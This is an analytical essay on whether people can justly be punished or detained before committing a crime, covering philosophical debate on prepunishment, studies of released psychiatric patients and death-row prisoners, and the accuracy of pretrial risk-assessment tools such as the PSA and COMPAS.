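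Beebee replies that the problem comes from predictability, not determinism. Suppose determinism is false and people have libertarian free will, which requires that earlier events do not settle their choices. Suppose also that the police have a cheap time machine. An officer travels a week ahead, watches Smith commit a crime and comes back. Nothing forces Smith to commit it, but the officer knows he will, and has as little reason to wait as Smilansky's police. If the time machine seems too far-fetched, so does complete prediction, which chaotic systems would prevent even if determinism were true.

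Lake reaches the same result by asking whether Smilansky means that Algy will not change his mind or that he cannot. If he means that Algy will not, a libertarian may also accept that there are facts about what Algy will do, and a psychic could pass them on to Ben. If he means that Algy cannot, many compatibilists will disagree, because they think a person can act differently if he would have acted differently had he chosen to. Lake's reply seems right. Smilansky has found a difficulty about foreknowledge that affects everyone who believes in punishment.

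Stephen Kearns gave compatibilists a different defence. He wrote, "Prepunishment is so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody", a line Smilansky (2008) quotes and answers in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*. Kearns's main worry was that the punishment might cause the crime. In Kaiserman's illustration, Jim jails Rosie for a future assault, which makes her so angry that she assaults him when she gets out. Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, reports that Smilansky gave up cases of this kind and defended his argument only for people who already fully intend the offence and will commit it whether or not they are punished first.

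Kearns thought that even a perfect predictor of what will happen might not know what would have happened otherwise. Kaiserman finds such knowledge ordinary. He knows, for example, that the sun will rise whether or not he eats a banana. But eating a banana has no effect on the sun, whereas a night in jail could affect an angry person in ways that are hard to predict. Kearns's worry is still a good reason for caution, although it would not help Algy, who speeds every day and will not be provoked by a fine.

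Beebee also doubts that common sense opposes prepunishment as firmly as Smilansky supposes. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 punishes any conduct in preparation for an intended act of terrorism. Many people probably support these laws because they prevent attacks, not because they punish intentions. Smilansky answered that conspirators are responsible for the conspiracy, and that this responsibility differs from that of people who carry out the crime. Greene partly agrees, because courts can convict someone of both a conspiracy and the completed crime, so he relies on the law of attempt instead.

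Michael Robinson offered compatibilists a simpler defence in 2010. To punish someone for a crime is partly to treat her as having committed it, and it is inappropriate to treat someone as having done what she has not done. Shatsky objects that I can appropriately treat a friend as someone who is going to die although she is not dead. He admits that this doesn't mean burying her today, which helps Robinson, because punishing Algy today seems closer to the burial. Lam (2016), in *On Smilansky’s Defense of Prepunishment*, also sides with Smilansky, arguing that if an offender is certain to carry out the offence, we have nothing to wait for. But Robinson's point applies even when the offence is certain. It also does not rule out prevention, since taking Algy's keys does not treat him as having already sped.

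Kaiserman calls the recent focus on compatibilism, which includes Matthew Talbert's *Compatibilism, Common Sense, and Prepunishment* (2009), "something of a red herring". Even if determinism is true, Algy can keep to the speed limit in some ordinary senses of "can", and one of those may be the sense that matters morally.

### Could a verdict come before the crime?

Roy Sorensen objects, according to Kaiserman, that a crime justifies a guilty verdict only if it helps to cause the verdict, and tomorrow's speeding cannot cause anything today. This objection does not depend on free will. Sorensen thinks it also explains why courts should not convict on statistics alone. Suppose only Alan or Beatrice could have committed a murder, and men committed 95% of past murders. A court should not convict Alan on that statistic, because the murder did not cause it. But the court might convict him on the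 word of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time, since the murder caused the testimony.

Kaiserman thinks Sorensen's rule is too strict. A witness may testify that, the day before a killing, the accused told her about a plan to kill. The killing did not cause this testimony, but a court may rely on it because the same intention led to both the conversation and the killing. Algy's radio call is evidence of the same kind. If Sorensen's rule also allows evidence that shares a cause with the crime, it no longer protects Algy. It would still protect a stranger whom the police picked out because people like him often speed, no matter how often the police were right about such people.

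### Remorse for something not yet done

Wringe (2012), in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, bases his objection on the purpose of punishment. On a communicative theory, such as Antony Duff's, the state punishes an offender to tell him that he did wrong and to make him feel remorse. Wringe holds, as quoted by Greene, that "it is logically impossible to feel remorse for something that one has not done". Ben can tell Algy that speeding would be wrong, but he would be warning Algy rather than punishing him.

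This explanation does not require determinism to be false, so compatibilists can use it. Duff regards his theory as a form of retributivism, the view that offenders deserve to suffer for what they did, so the explanation may also answer New's challenge to retributivists. Better forecasts would not weaken it, because Algy would still have committed no offence to be sorry for. It is also compatible with prevention, since a locked gate across Wilderness One would keep Algy from speeding without condemning him for it.

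Kaiserman doubts that remorse has to come after the crime. He imagines a version of Algy who sees nothing wrong with speeding until he is prepunished and has to face the victims of road accidents. Algy then understands that speeding is wrong, but he knows himself well enough to predict that he will do it again one day when he is late. He sincerely regrets this and wishes his will were stronger. The story is believable, but much of what Algy regrets is already true of him, since he has sped for years and is already weak-willed. Ben could have taught him the same thing by punishing him for an earlier offence.

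Kaiserman's better reply is that most people think the state may punish a terrorist who will never repent, which it could not do if remorse were the only purpose of punishment. A defender of Wringe can answer that the state must at least address the offender about something he did, whether or not he listens. This answer is reasonable, but it will persuade only people who already think communication is an essential part of punishment.

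Lake's related argument depends less on a full theory of punishment. The law excuses people who cannot understand what they did or why it was wrong, and a person who has no idea that he will commit a crime can hardly find his punishment reasonable. Williams adds that it would be repugnant to punish a baby for crimes it will commit as an adult. Kaiserman answers that it would be just as repugnant to punish an old man who has lost all memory of his crimes and the capacity to regret them. This suggests that something other than timing makes the baby's case so bad, but it does not justify prepunishing an adult who is merely baffled by the charge.

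### Paying before or after

New claimed that retributivists in particular should accept prepunishment. In a 2013 passage that Tomlin quotes, Joseph Q. Adams defended him by arguing that retributivists care about maintaining justice over time. On this view, a punishment at one time makes up for a wrong at another, and the wrong need not come first. Shelly Kagan's view that people should get what they deserve over their whole lives also supports this conclusion.

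Milevski disagrees. On the traditional view, whatever makes someone deserve a thing has to happen before he deserves it. Fred Feldman's counterexample is soldiers who volunteer for a suicide mission and seem to deserve honours before they leave. Milevski finds the example interesting but not enough to overturn the traditional view. The soldiers may also deserve the honours because volunteering was itself brave. Kaiserman replies that many people would say a soldier who backed out had never deserved the honour.

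Milevski also argues that punishing Algy in advance is paradoxical for a retributivist. She needs him to speed, because otherwise she has punished an innocent man, so she has to insist on crimes to justify a practice meant to prevent them. This argument fails against New, because Ben is not trying to prevent anything. But it does show something unattractive in Ben's position, since once he has cashed the cheque, he has a reason to hope that Algy breaks the law.

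Tomlin doubts that prepunishment is permissible, but assumes it is for the sake of argument and asks whether retributivists should then prefer it. The answer depends partly on whether delay matters, so that it is a greater injustice for a murderer to go unpunished for ten years than to go to prison at once. It also depends on whether a future offender deserves punishment already or only once he offends. On the second view, punishing him early creates an injustice that his crime later cancels.

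| | He already deserves punishment | He will deserve it only after the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Delay matters | Always prefer prepunishment | Prefer whichever punishment is closer in time to the crime, perhaps with a bias towards afterwards |
| Delay does not matter | No preference | No preference, or prefer to wait if unjust punishment is worse than unjust delay |

The bias towards waiting comes from the common belief that punishing the innocent is worse than letting the guilty go free. Some retributivists would also have to regard ordinary trials as second best, a regrettable result of our poor foresight. Tomlin does not find this especially worrying for someone who already accepts prepunishment. Others may think it a good reason not to accept prepunishment, since a court with perfect foresight would then have to imprison a murderer as soon as he deserved it, perhaps years before he met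 his victim.

If an offender can be punished before his crime, he may seem entitled to commit it. Lake imagines Algy happily paying the fine so that he is free to speed. According to Williams, New had replied that a customer has a right to goods because the seller agreed to supply them, whereas the state has made no such agreement with an offender. Tomlin adds that the same problem would arise for ordinary punishment. A man who served twenty years for a murder he did not commit has not earned the right to commit one. The objection therefore does little to show that prepunishment is wrong in principle, though a driver who has already paid his fine might still feel entitled to speed.

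On Victor Tadros's different account of punishment, people who do serious wrong acquire a duty to help protect others from similar wrongs, and the state may make them bear the burden of doing so. Algy has no such duty yet, because he has not done anything. Kaiserman accepts this but argues that Ben may impose the burden now if he knows that the duty will arise. He compares this to contract law, which in many countries lets a customer sue as soon as it is clear that a supplier will not deliver. The comparison supports early compensation better than early punishment, because a supplier who pays compensation has not been convicted of anything.

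### Deterrence on Friday

Milevski thinks utilitarians, who judge a practice by its consequences, can do better than retributivists. He distinguishes weak prepunishment, after which a person can still commit the crime, from a strong form that prevents it. He admits that strong prepunishment would not really be punishment, because there would be no crime to punish. But with complete knowledge of future crimes, it would be a perfect system of prevention, and he counts utilitarianism's ability to justify such a system in the theory's favour. He has no answer to the problem of proportion. If a man were determined to commit a trivial offence, utilitarians might have to detain him for years to stop him.

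Greene (2021) argues in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* that prepunishment has a deeper flaw, because it removes the threat that keeps many people honest. In Greene's example, an imaginary company called MegaTech lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays. On Mondays it fires anyone whom its reliable predictors expect to steal. An employee who reaches the vault on Friday knows that nothing he does now can get him fired on Monday, so the policy gives him no reason to be honest. Many people whom only fear of punishment would stop from stealing would therefore take the money at MegaTech, so it fires them on Monday for what they would have done without the usual threat. A country that relied entirely on prepunishment would lock up everyone who would commit a crime if they could get away with it.

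The same thing can happen in a system that punishes both before and after a crime. Suppose the police catch 80% of future offenders in advance and 10% of the rest afterwards. They punish 82% in all, but someone about to commit a crime faces only a 10% risk of punishment. Swapping the two rates leaves the total at 82% but raises that risk to 80%. Greene recommends keeping ordinary punishment much more credible than prepunishment. He also suggests waiting for a substantial step, such as buying a gun, so that people can still avoid the prediction.

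Kaiserman thinks that prepunishment could add to deterrence if the state used it only for people it could not punish later. Suppose the police could convict 50% of murderers afterwards, another 20% only in advance, and the remaining 30% never. With ordinary punishment alone, a potential murderer faces a 50% chance of conviction. Prepunishing the 20% raises this to 70%. Someone who is about to kill and has not been prepunished can rule out being in the 20%. His chance of conviction is then 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, which is still higher than with ordinary punishment alone.

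Kaiserman points out that nobody needs to go to prison to produce this last effect. The police could write to the people in the 20% instead, and a man who had received no letter could make the same calculation. He thinks prepunishment might still do some good earlier on, by giving people a reason not to let resentments grow and giving parents and teachers a reason to guide children away from crime. At MegaTech nobody faces punishment afterwards, so the 62.5% falls to zero.

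Greene's objection gets stronger as predictions improve, because better predictions make it more tempting to give up ordinary punishment. The objection does not apply to guarding the vault.

### When prevention is possible

Kaiserman concludes that nothing is wrong with prepunishment in principle, but he sets narrow conditions. The state must know beyond reasonable doubt that the person will commit the crime, be unable or unwilling to prevent it, and be unable to punish him justifiably afterwards. If Ben can hold Algy overnight, he can usually hold him until after 10:31, and as long as he might do that, he does not know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman answers that Algy may be determined to speed whenever he gets out. Only a life sentence or constant surveillance would then stop him, and either would be absurd for a speeding offence. So Ben decides not to prevent the speeding, and can then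 treat it as certain.

This works for speeding because society can tolerate some speeding. It would rarely work for murder, since no decent police force would let a killing go ahead to confirm that it had punished the right man. Kaiserman's argument therefore mostly covers crimes that are too minor to be worth preventing or that nobody can prevent, like Charles's assault.

New's argument doesn't support detention that prevents a crime, because he accepted that the offence has to happen. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that this requirement rules out executing a future murderer, and often imprisoning him too. A state that detains someone to prevent a crime needs another justification, perhaps the one it gives for quarantine, which does not involve blame. Williams argues that a believer in desert should consider the detainee innocent of the prevented crime, so the state owes him compensation,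 or at least as comfortable a confinement as it can manage. If he was also planning the crime, the state may punish him separately for the plan. Since the precogs predict when the crime would happen, he should go free once that time has passed, but a prediction that someone is simply dangerous provides no such date.

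## Patients held as dangerous and then released

New York State held Johnnie Baxstrom for more than four years on a prediction that he would be dangerous, with no date set for his release. Police in Rochester arrested him in 1958, when he was 41, and a court sentenced him to at most three years in prison for assault. In 1961 officials decided that he was mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora State Hospital, which the prison department ran for convicts with mental illness. His sentence ended that December, but Dannemora kept him because psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital.

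While he was there, nobody could find out whether the psychiatrists were right, which is the preemptive intervention problem that Matsumi and Solove describe. Doctors may think a patient is quiet because he is on a locked ward, and they may take an attack on another patient as proof that they were right about him. The problem also affects research on bail, but it is worse in a hospital that confines everyone its doctors consider dangerous.

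If a doctor releases a patient who then kills someone, newspapers report the mistake. But a doctor who detains a harmless patient for ten years never finds out, so doctors can go through a whole career without learning how many of their patients they could safely have released.

Court-ordered releases are one of the few ways to check predictions that patients are dangerous. Judges order them because the state has broken the law, so whole groups of patients are released whom doctors wanted to keep in the hospital.

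### The Baxstrom transfers

Baxstrom began petitioning the courts in 1962. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection because other people facing commitment could have a jury trial and he could not. The state had also kept him in a prison department hospital without a proper review of whether he was dangerously mentally ill. The Court ruled on procedure and did not find that he was harmless. The state moved him to a civil hospital, a jury then found that he was not mentally ill, and he went free in May 1966. He died in Baltimore the next month during epileptic seizures.

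Hundreds of other patients were in the same legal position. The state transferred 967 of them from Dannemora and a second hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff feared the patients. In 1970 Henry Steadman, a sociologist at the state's Department of Mental Hygiene, began tracing them with colleagues including Joseph Cocozza. The team obtained hospital records for all 967 and studied 246 in detail, a random sample of 199 men and all 47 women. It used arrest and conviction records to track crimes.

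*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that after four years about half the patients were still in civil hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) reports that only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane during the follow-up. In the detailed sample, 20% had some record of assault, usually in hospital. Over an average of about two and a half years, police arrested 21 (17%) of the 121 people in the sample who had left hospital, and courts convicted nine (7%). Only three of their 17 convictions were for felonies: grand larceny, possessing a dangerous weapon and robbery.

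Arrests are a poor measure of danger, because they include public drunkenness and leave out assaults that end in a return to hospital. The team later counted only violence against people that had led to arrest or readmission, and found that 14 of 98 released patients had committed it. Unlike most of the others, those 14 tended to be under 50 and to score at least 5 out of 15 on a scale of past criminality, which took account of juvenile records and earlier violent convictions.

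| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| All others | 3 | 59 | 62 |
| Total | 14 | 84 | 98 |

Detaining everyone in the top row would have stopped 11 of the 14 violent patients, but it would also have meant holding 25 others. The likelihood ratio is about 2.6, near the bottom of the range that Pollanen gives for violence scores in American courts today. Predicting that nobody would be violent would have produced 14 errors, compared with 28 using the flag. That comparison treats a missed assault and a needless detention as equally bad, which few people would accept. But the flag probably looks better here than it would elsewhere, since the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing how these same patients had behaved.

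### What the transfers could not test

Half of the patients never left hospital, so the transfers showed only how they behaved in a less secure hospital, not how they would behave if free. Hospital staff decided who could leave, but Steadman found that they did not release only the safest patients. Those with a record of assault were released almost as often as the rest, and it mattered more whether someone outside was willing to take them in.

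Age is a bigger difficulty, because the patients had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane and were about 47 when they moved. The 26 who went back to those hospitals had an average age of 33. A psychiatrist may have correctly predicted that a man of 33 was dangerous but been wrong to keep repeating the prediction until he was 47. Treatment may have helped too, or long confinement may have left some patients too dependent or unwell to hurt anyone. Steadman warned that his results might not apply to newly admitted defendants, who averaged about 30. He also told the director of Matteawan that he was not calling for such hospitals to close.

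The records also missed some violence. Seven of the 14 violent patients had gone back to hospital without being arrested, and others may have hurt someone without being arrested or readmitted. The true rate must be at least as high as the recorded one, but nobody can say how much higher it is.

Psychiatrists' opinions had some predictive value. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6% of these had a recorded assault in the first four years after transfer, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. Part of the gap must come from age, since the approved patients were roughly ten years older and more of them died during the follow-up. The doctors may have ranked patients by risk fairly well but set the wrong threshold for release.

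### The Farview patients

Seven patients at Farview State Hospital in Pennsylvania sued in 1969 on behalf of everyone held there on the same terms. A federal court ruled for them in *Dixon v. Attorney General of Commonwealth of Pa* (1971), and 586 patients left maximum security although nobody had officially declared them cured. For *The Criminally Insane*, Thornberry and Jacoby followed them through hospital and police records and interviewed many of the people involved, including former patients. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989) reports that 14% of the former patients had assaulted someone in the community within four years.

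The New York figure was also 14%, but it covered a shorter period and used a different definition, so the exact match means little. Still, a similar result in a second state makes it less likely that New York's doctors were unusually timid. The Farview study shares the problems of age and undetected violence, since former patients have good reason not to tell an interviewer about an assault. One in seven is a high rate of violence by ordinary standards, and anyone living near a released patient could reasonably want supervision, but it is much harder to justify maximum security for the other six on the basis of that rate.

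The evidence is weaker when officials choose whom to release. WSIPP (2007), a report by Washington State's public policy research institute, followed sex offenders whom the state had considered for civil commitment but had not committed. Over six years, officials referred 13 of them, about 10%, for commitment again, and courts committed eight. These people had seemed safer than the ones the state kept, so their record is weak evidence about the others. Some also went back into confinement before the six years ended, so they had less time to reoffend.

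From September 1971, New York required two psychiatrists to tell the court whether a defendant unfit for trial was dangerous. The statute defined a dangerous person, in effect, as someone whose presence was dangerous to others. In the same period, a Pennsylvania task force on mental health law decided that psychiatrists had no expertise in predicting dangerousness. Steadman was dismayed that legislators were asking for more predictions before anyone had shown how to make them. He found that judges in New York agreed with psychiatrists' recommendations about 90% of the time, so the psychiatrists were largely making the decision.

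### Barefoot v. Estelle

In 1978, a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. He could be sentenced to death only if the jury also found "a probability" that he would commit further violence and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, testified for the state without examining him. They answered questions about a hypothetical man with Barefoot's record, which contained four convictions besides the murder, none of them for violence. Grigson put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute", whether or not the man was in prison. The jury took an hour to decide.

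In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists were wrong in about two out of three predictions of long-term violence. The Court upheld the death sentence anyway. Justice Byron White noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and wrote that barring their testimony would be "somewhat like asking us to disinvent the wheel". The Court had already allowed juries to consider future danger, and he saw little sense in letting laypeople predict it while silencing doctors. He added that judges and parole boards made such predictions every day, and that the defence could challenge mistaken psychiatrists by cross-examining them and calling its own experts.

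Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that cross-examination could not correct jurors' excessive trust in medical testimony. He added that a layperson with the right statistics could predict violence at least as well as a psychiatrist. He also cited researchers who suspected that psychiatrists overpredict violence because they fear blame for releasing someone who then commits it.

Blackmun's argument was stronger. Barefoot's lawyers called no expert at the trial, so the jury never heard the correction that White was relying on. Bail and parole decisions are also poor comparisons, because an official can reverse them. But the figure of two in three did not describe Barefoot. It came from research on people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness, and nobody knew the rate for murderers with no earlier record of violence. The lack of a known rate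 weakens Grigson's testimony most, because he claimed to be certain.

Even a correct prediction would not have justified executing Barefoot as prevention. The alternative was life in prison, so the execution could prevent only the violence he would have committed despite his guards. Texas had made the forecast a condition of the death sentence, and a forecast cannot make someone more deserving, so a supporter of the death penalty cannot defend the sentence solely on the ground that he deserved to die for the murder. Texas executed him in 1984, which ended any chance of testing the forecast. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history".

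### Prisoners who left death row

Between 1974 and 1988, 92 people whom juries had judged a continuing threat left death row in Texas, mostly because the authorities commuted their sentences after appeal rulings on matters such as jury selection. Marquart and colleagues compared them with 107 murderers who had received life sentences because their juries had not found them dangerous. The former death-row prisoners spent an average of about six years among ordinary prisoners and committed serious violent offences at a yearly rate of 1.6 per 100 prisoners, compared with 2.6 for those serving life sentences.

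Two of the 92 killed again. Noe Beltran murdered a fellow gang member in prison after an appeals court overturned his death sentence for lack of evidence that he would be dangerous. Kenneth Stogsdill left prison in 1980 and moved to California, where a court convicted him of another murder in 1985. Grigson had also predicted that a third prisoner, Randall Dale Adams, would be dangerous. Adams was later released, and Marquart and colleagues write that his innocence of the original murder is widely acknowledged.

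One of their results supports the juries' predictions. Nineteen other murderers received life sentences even though the jury had predicted further violence. Four of them (21%) were violent in prison, compared with 10 of the 85 (12%) whom juries had expected to be safe. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Later studies produced less favorable results. *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013) examined 115 men in Oregon, where juries answer the same question as in Texas. Juries had predicted violence for 78 of them and rejected that prediction for 37. Over an average of 15 years, about one man in ten in each group injured someone in a moderately serious assault or committed at least three assaults of any kind. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, meaning the jury's answer did not help predict how a man would behave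 in prison. A man whose jury had not expected further violence committed the only killing. Juries had predicted violence for all 11 defendants whose severe mental illness later required medication, and for all nine whose crimes involved maiming or torture.

Expert testimony did not make the forecasts accurate. *A Shortcut to Death*, a law review article on Texas juries, mentions a study of 155 capital cases in which experts had predicted future danger. By Reidy and colleagues' figures, about 5% of those prisoners later committed an assault causing injuries that needed more than first aid.

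Prisons restrain people, as hospitals do, so all these studies share some of the same limitations. A man who would rob strangers may hurt nobody in a cell, and courts in both Texas and Oregon let jurors consider what he might do outside. Death row is more restrictive than the rest of prison, and 50 of the 78 Oregon men with adverse predictions went there, which could have hidden a real difference between the two groups. In *Life and death in the lone star state*, Cunningham, Sorensen and colleagues (2011) studied 111 Texas prisoners who had left death row and joined the general prison population. About 8% committed a serious assault over an average of 18 years, and none killed anyone. Death row therefore cannot explain all of the good behaviour, but being in prison might. Only 12 of Marquart's former death-row prisoners were released, too few to show how the rest would have behaved outside.

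"A probability" of violence does not have to mean more than half, so a low rate of violence does not show that each jury answered the question wrongly. The lack of any difference between the Oregon groups is stronger evidence against the juries, because it holds however they understood "probability".

Good behaviour does not always help a prisoner. *Futures Past* (Roberts, 2022) describes James, a Texas prisoner whose lawyers argued 17 years after his trial that he had become a model inmate and that the jury's forecast had been wrong. The Supreme Court and the state's parole board both refused to help him.

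### Confinement as quarantine

Someone who accepts these error rates can still defend preventive detention by comparing it to quarantine. In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979), the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued that if the state may isolate carriers of a serious disease to protect others, it may isolate dangerous people for the same reason, without having to blame them. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have built a theory of criminal justice on this comparison, because they deny that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve punishment. They mainly propose it as a replacement for punishing people who have already committed crimes. Under their theory, the state must also restrict people no more than is necessary for safety, look after those it holds, and try to make them fit for release.

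Critics object that a dangerous person does harm by choice, whereas a virus spreads regardless of what its carrier wants. They argue that confining someone before he has made that choice denies him the chance to decide against it. The legal philosopher Alec Walen argues that autonomous adults are entitled to be presumed law-abiding, but can lose that presumption by committing a serious crime. On this view, the state could sometimes detain a convicted murderer because he is dangerous, but not someone with the same risk score who has committed no serious crime.

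However, the harm a disease causes can depend largely on what the carrier chooses to do. Mary Mallon, the New York cook known as Typhoid Mary, carried typhoid without being ill. Health officials isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910 on the condition that she stop cooking for others. She went back to cooking, people fell ill, and officials confined her from 1915 until she died in 1938. Her case supports Schoeman's comparison, but it is an uncomfortable precedent because a decent income from other work might have made those 23 years of isolation unnecessary.

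Ordinary quarantine also has many false positives, which weakens the objection about error. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments told the contacts of infected people to stay at home for 14 days, although most of those contacts never caught the virus. People could accept this partly because the restriction was short, whereas the Baxstrom patients had spent an average of 14 years in maximum security. An error rate that is reasonable for a two-week restriction may be indefensible when people are held for a decade.

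How long confinement lasts also depends on what would end it. A person in quarantine can go home after a negative test or when the incubation period is over. There is no equivalent test for a patient whom doctors call dangerous, and while he is on a locked ward he cannot provide the best evidence in his favour, which is living outside without harming anyone. Defenders of the quarantine model can reply that the duty of minimal restriction requires the state to create such evidence, through regular reviews at which it must justify further detention, and through supervised leave or a move to a less secure place.

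The New York transfers moved 967 patients from secure hospitals to less restrictive civil ones. Only 26 went back to a secure hospital within four and a half years, so a civil hospital, or no hospital, was enough for nearly all the others. By Pereboom and Caruso's standard, the state had been restricting most of them more than it needed to, even if many still required care. The same standard rules out executing someone like Barefoot to prevent future crimes, because prison restricts him less.

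Compensation is a harder question. People in quarantine give up their freedom for everyone else's benefit, so the public arguably owes them something in return. Smilansky used this to object to theories that reject desert. He argued that if nobody deserves confinement, prisons would have to compensate inmates for their lost liberty by being so pleasant that they would no longer deter crime, a result he called "funishment". One reply is that confinement is unpleasant even in a comfortable room, and that decent conditions need not be luxurious. The objection has little force for people detained purely on a prediction, since compensating someone who has committed no offence does not reward an offence.

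A state cannot tell which of the people it holds on a prediction are false positives, so to compensate them it would have to pay everyone it holds. Those payments would give hospitals and legislators a financial reason to notice unnecessary detention, which now costs them little more than the price of a bed. But to learn which patients they could safely release, they would still have to move some to less secure places and see what happened.

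## Risk scores in American criminal courts

Predictions are easier to check in American criminal courts than in locked hospitals, because courts release people every day and police records show who is arrested again. Courts also make predictions on a larger scale. Pollanen reports that they assess more than a million defendants a year with statistical tools, and judges use the results when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

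### From a record to a recommendation

The most widely used tool in state courts is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The software converts nine facts about a defendant (his age and eight items from his criminal history) into two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag. The scores are for the risk that he will miss a court date and the risk that he will be arrested again, and the flag is for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these results into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring, so a defendant with the same scores could be recommended for release in one county and cash bail in the next.

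COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. The philosopher Robert Long writes in *Fairness in machine learning* that the software uses 137 items, some from a questionnaire, although Equivant says that it uses only six to predict reoffending before trial.

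With either tool, somebody has to choose the score at which a defendant is flagged as "high risk." How judges use that flag varies by court. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, a judge makes the first decision alone at a computer, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and sometimes the PSA, and the judge can look up the defendant's record. In New Jersey, according to Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), a court may detain someone based on the recommendation alone.

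### How strong a violence flag would have to be

Serious violence is the harm that best justifies keeping someone in jail, but it is much rarer than the other outcomes these tools predict. In most jurisdictions, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial, compared with 20% to 30% for any offence.

Pollanen works out how informative a flag has to be at such low rates. Let π be the base rate and α the share of flags that a court wants to be correct. The odds that a flagged person will offend are the likelihood ratio (LR) multiplied by the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π). For a share α of flags to be correct, those odds must be at least α/(1 − α). Dividing by the base-rate odds gives

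LR ≥ [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − π)/π].

At a 3% base rate, the second bracket is 97/3. If a court wants half its flags to be correct, α = 0.5 and the first bracket is 1, so the ratio must be at least about 32. If it wants three flags in four to be correct, the first bracket is 3 and the ratio must be at least 97. The result follows from the laws of probability, so it applies equally to a points table, a neural network and a judge's hunch.

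| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% of flags to be correct | For 50% | For 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |

Pollanen measured the accuracy of a real tool, COMPAS, using records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, published by the news organisation ProPublica. The COMPAS flag for violence identified 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for a violent offence and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the others, so the likelihood ratio was about 4.3 (margin of error 3.1 to 5.8). Violent re-arrest was common in these data, at 17.3%, because the definition covered more than violent felonies committed before trial. At that base rate, 47% of the flags were correct. The table applies the same ratio to lower rates of violence.

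| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct | People detained per offence prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 12.5 |
| 3% | 12% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 17.3% (Broward County) | 47% | 2.1 |

These projections assume that COMPAS would separate people equally well if the outcome were rarer and more serious, which the Broward data cannot show. But direct counts from elsewhere are similar. Mayson cites figures from Kentucky, where 8.6% of defendants with the PSA's violence flag were arrested for a violent offence within six months. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, followed more than 15,000 felony defendants released by judges in the New Mexico county that includes Albuquerque. Among those with both the highest PSA score and the violence flag, 7% were charged with a new violent felony before trial and 71% faced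 no new charge of any kind. Judges may have kept the most alarming flagged defendants in jail, so the rate for all flagged defendants could be higher.

Evaluations of these tools usually report a different number, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A validation of the PSA in Kentucky found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence. The AUC does not depend on how common the harm is, which makes it useful for comparing tools but a poor guide for a judge. Pollanen estimates that at an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are correct if half of all defendants would offend, and about 10% are correct if 3% would.

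### Better labels and heavier policing

Developers often respond to disappointing results by recalibrating a tool, which means adjusting its scores to match the rates at which people offend. This does not change the likelihood ratio. If analysts find that 12% of people with a score of 8 or more commit a violent offence, they can replace "high risk" with "12%" on the report, but the court will still flag the same people. The new label is still useful, because a judge who would jail a "high risk" defendant without much thought may hesitate over one who has an 88% chance of not committing a violent offence.

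Heavier policing is harder to correct for. The hypothetical groups described earlier have equal rates of violence, but 64% of flags are correct in the less policed group and 11% in the more policed one. In the model behind these figures, the tool counts ten possible entries on a person's record, such as arrests. Each entry appears for 15% of harmless people in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed one. A flag requires several entries, and the chance of having several grows much faster than the chance of having any one of them. So although each entry is only a little over twice as common among harmless people in the more policed group, the false positive rate is about thirteen times as high, and the likelihood ratio drops from 56.7 to 4.2.

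No tool in use has a ratio near 56.7, so the model shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Pollanen also looks for the pattern in Broward County, where Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and a false positive rate for violence 2.9 times as high. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the two groups also had different re-arrest rates, which alone would make their false positive rates differ.

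### The number needed to detain

The last column of the Broward table gives what Pollanen calls the number needed to detain, which is 1 divided by the share of correct flags. It adapts medicine's "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must take a drug for one of them to benefit. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a court would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, and eight of the nine would not have committed one. Effective medical treatments have numbers between 3 and 100, but patients accept a treatment in the hope that it will help them, whereas the eight detainees do not benefit from being jailed.

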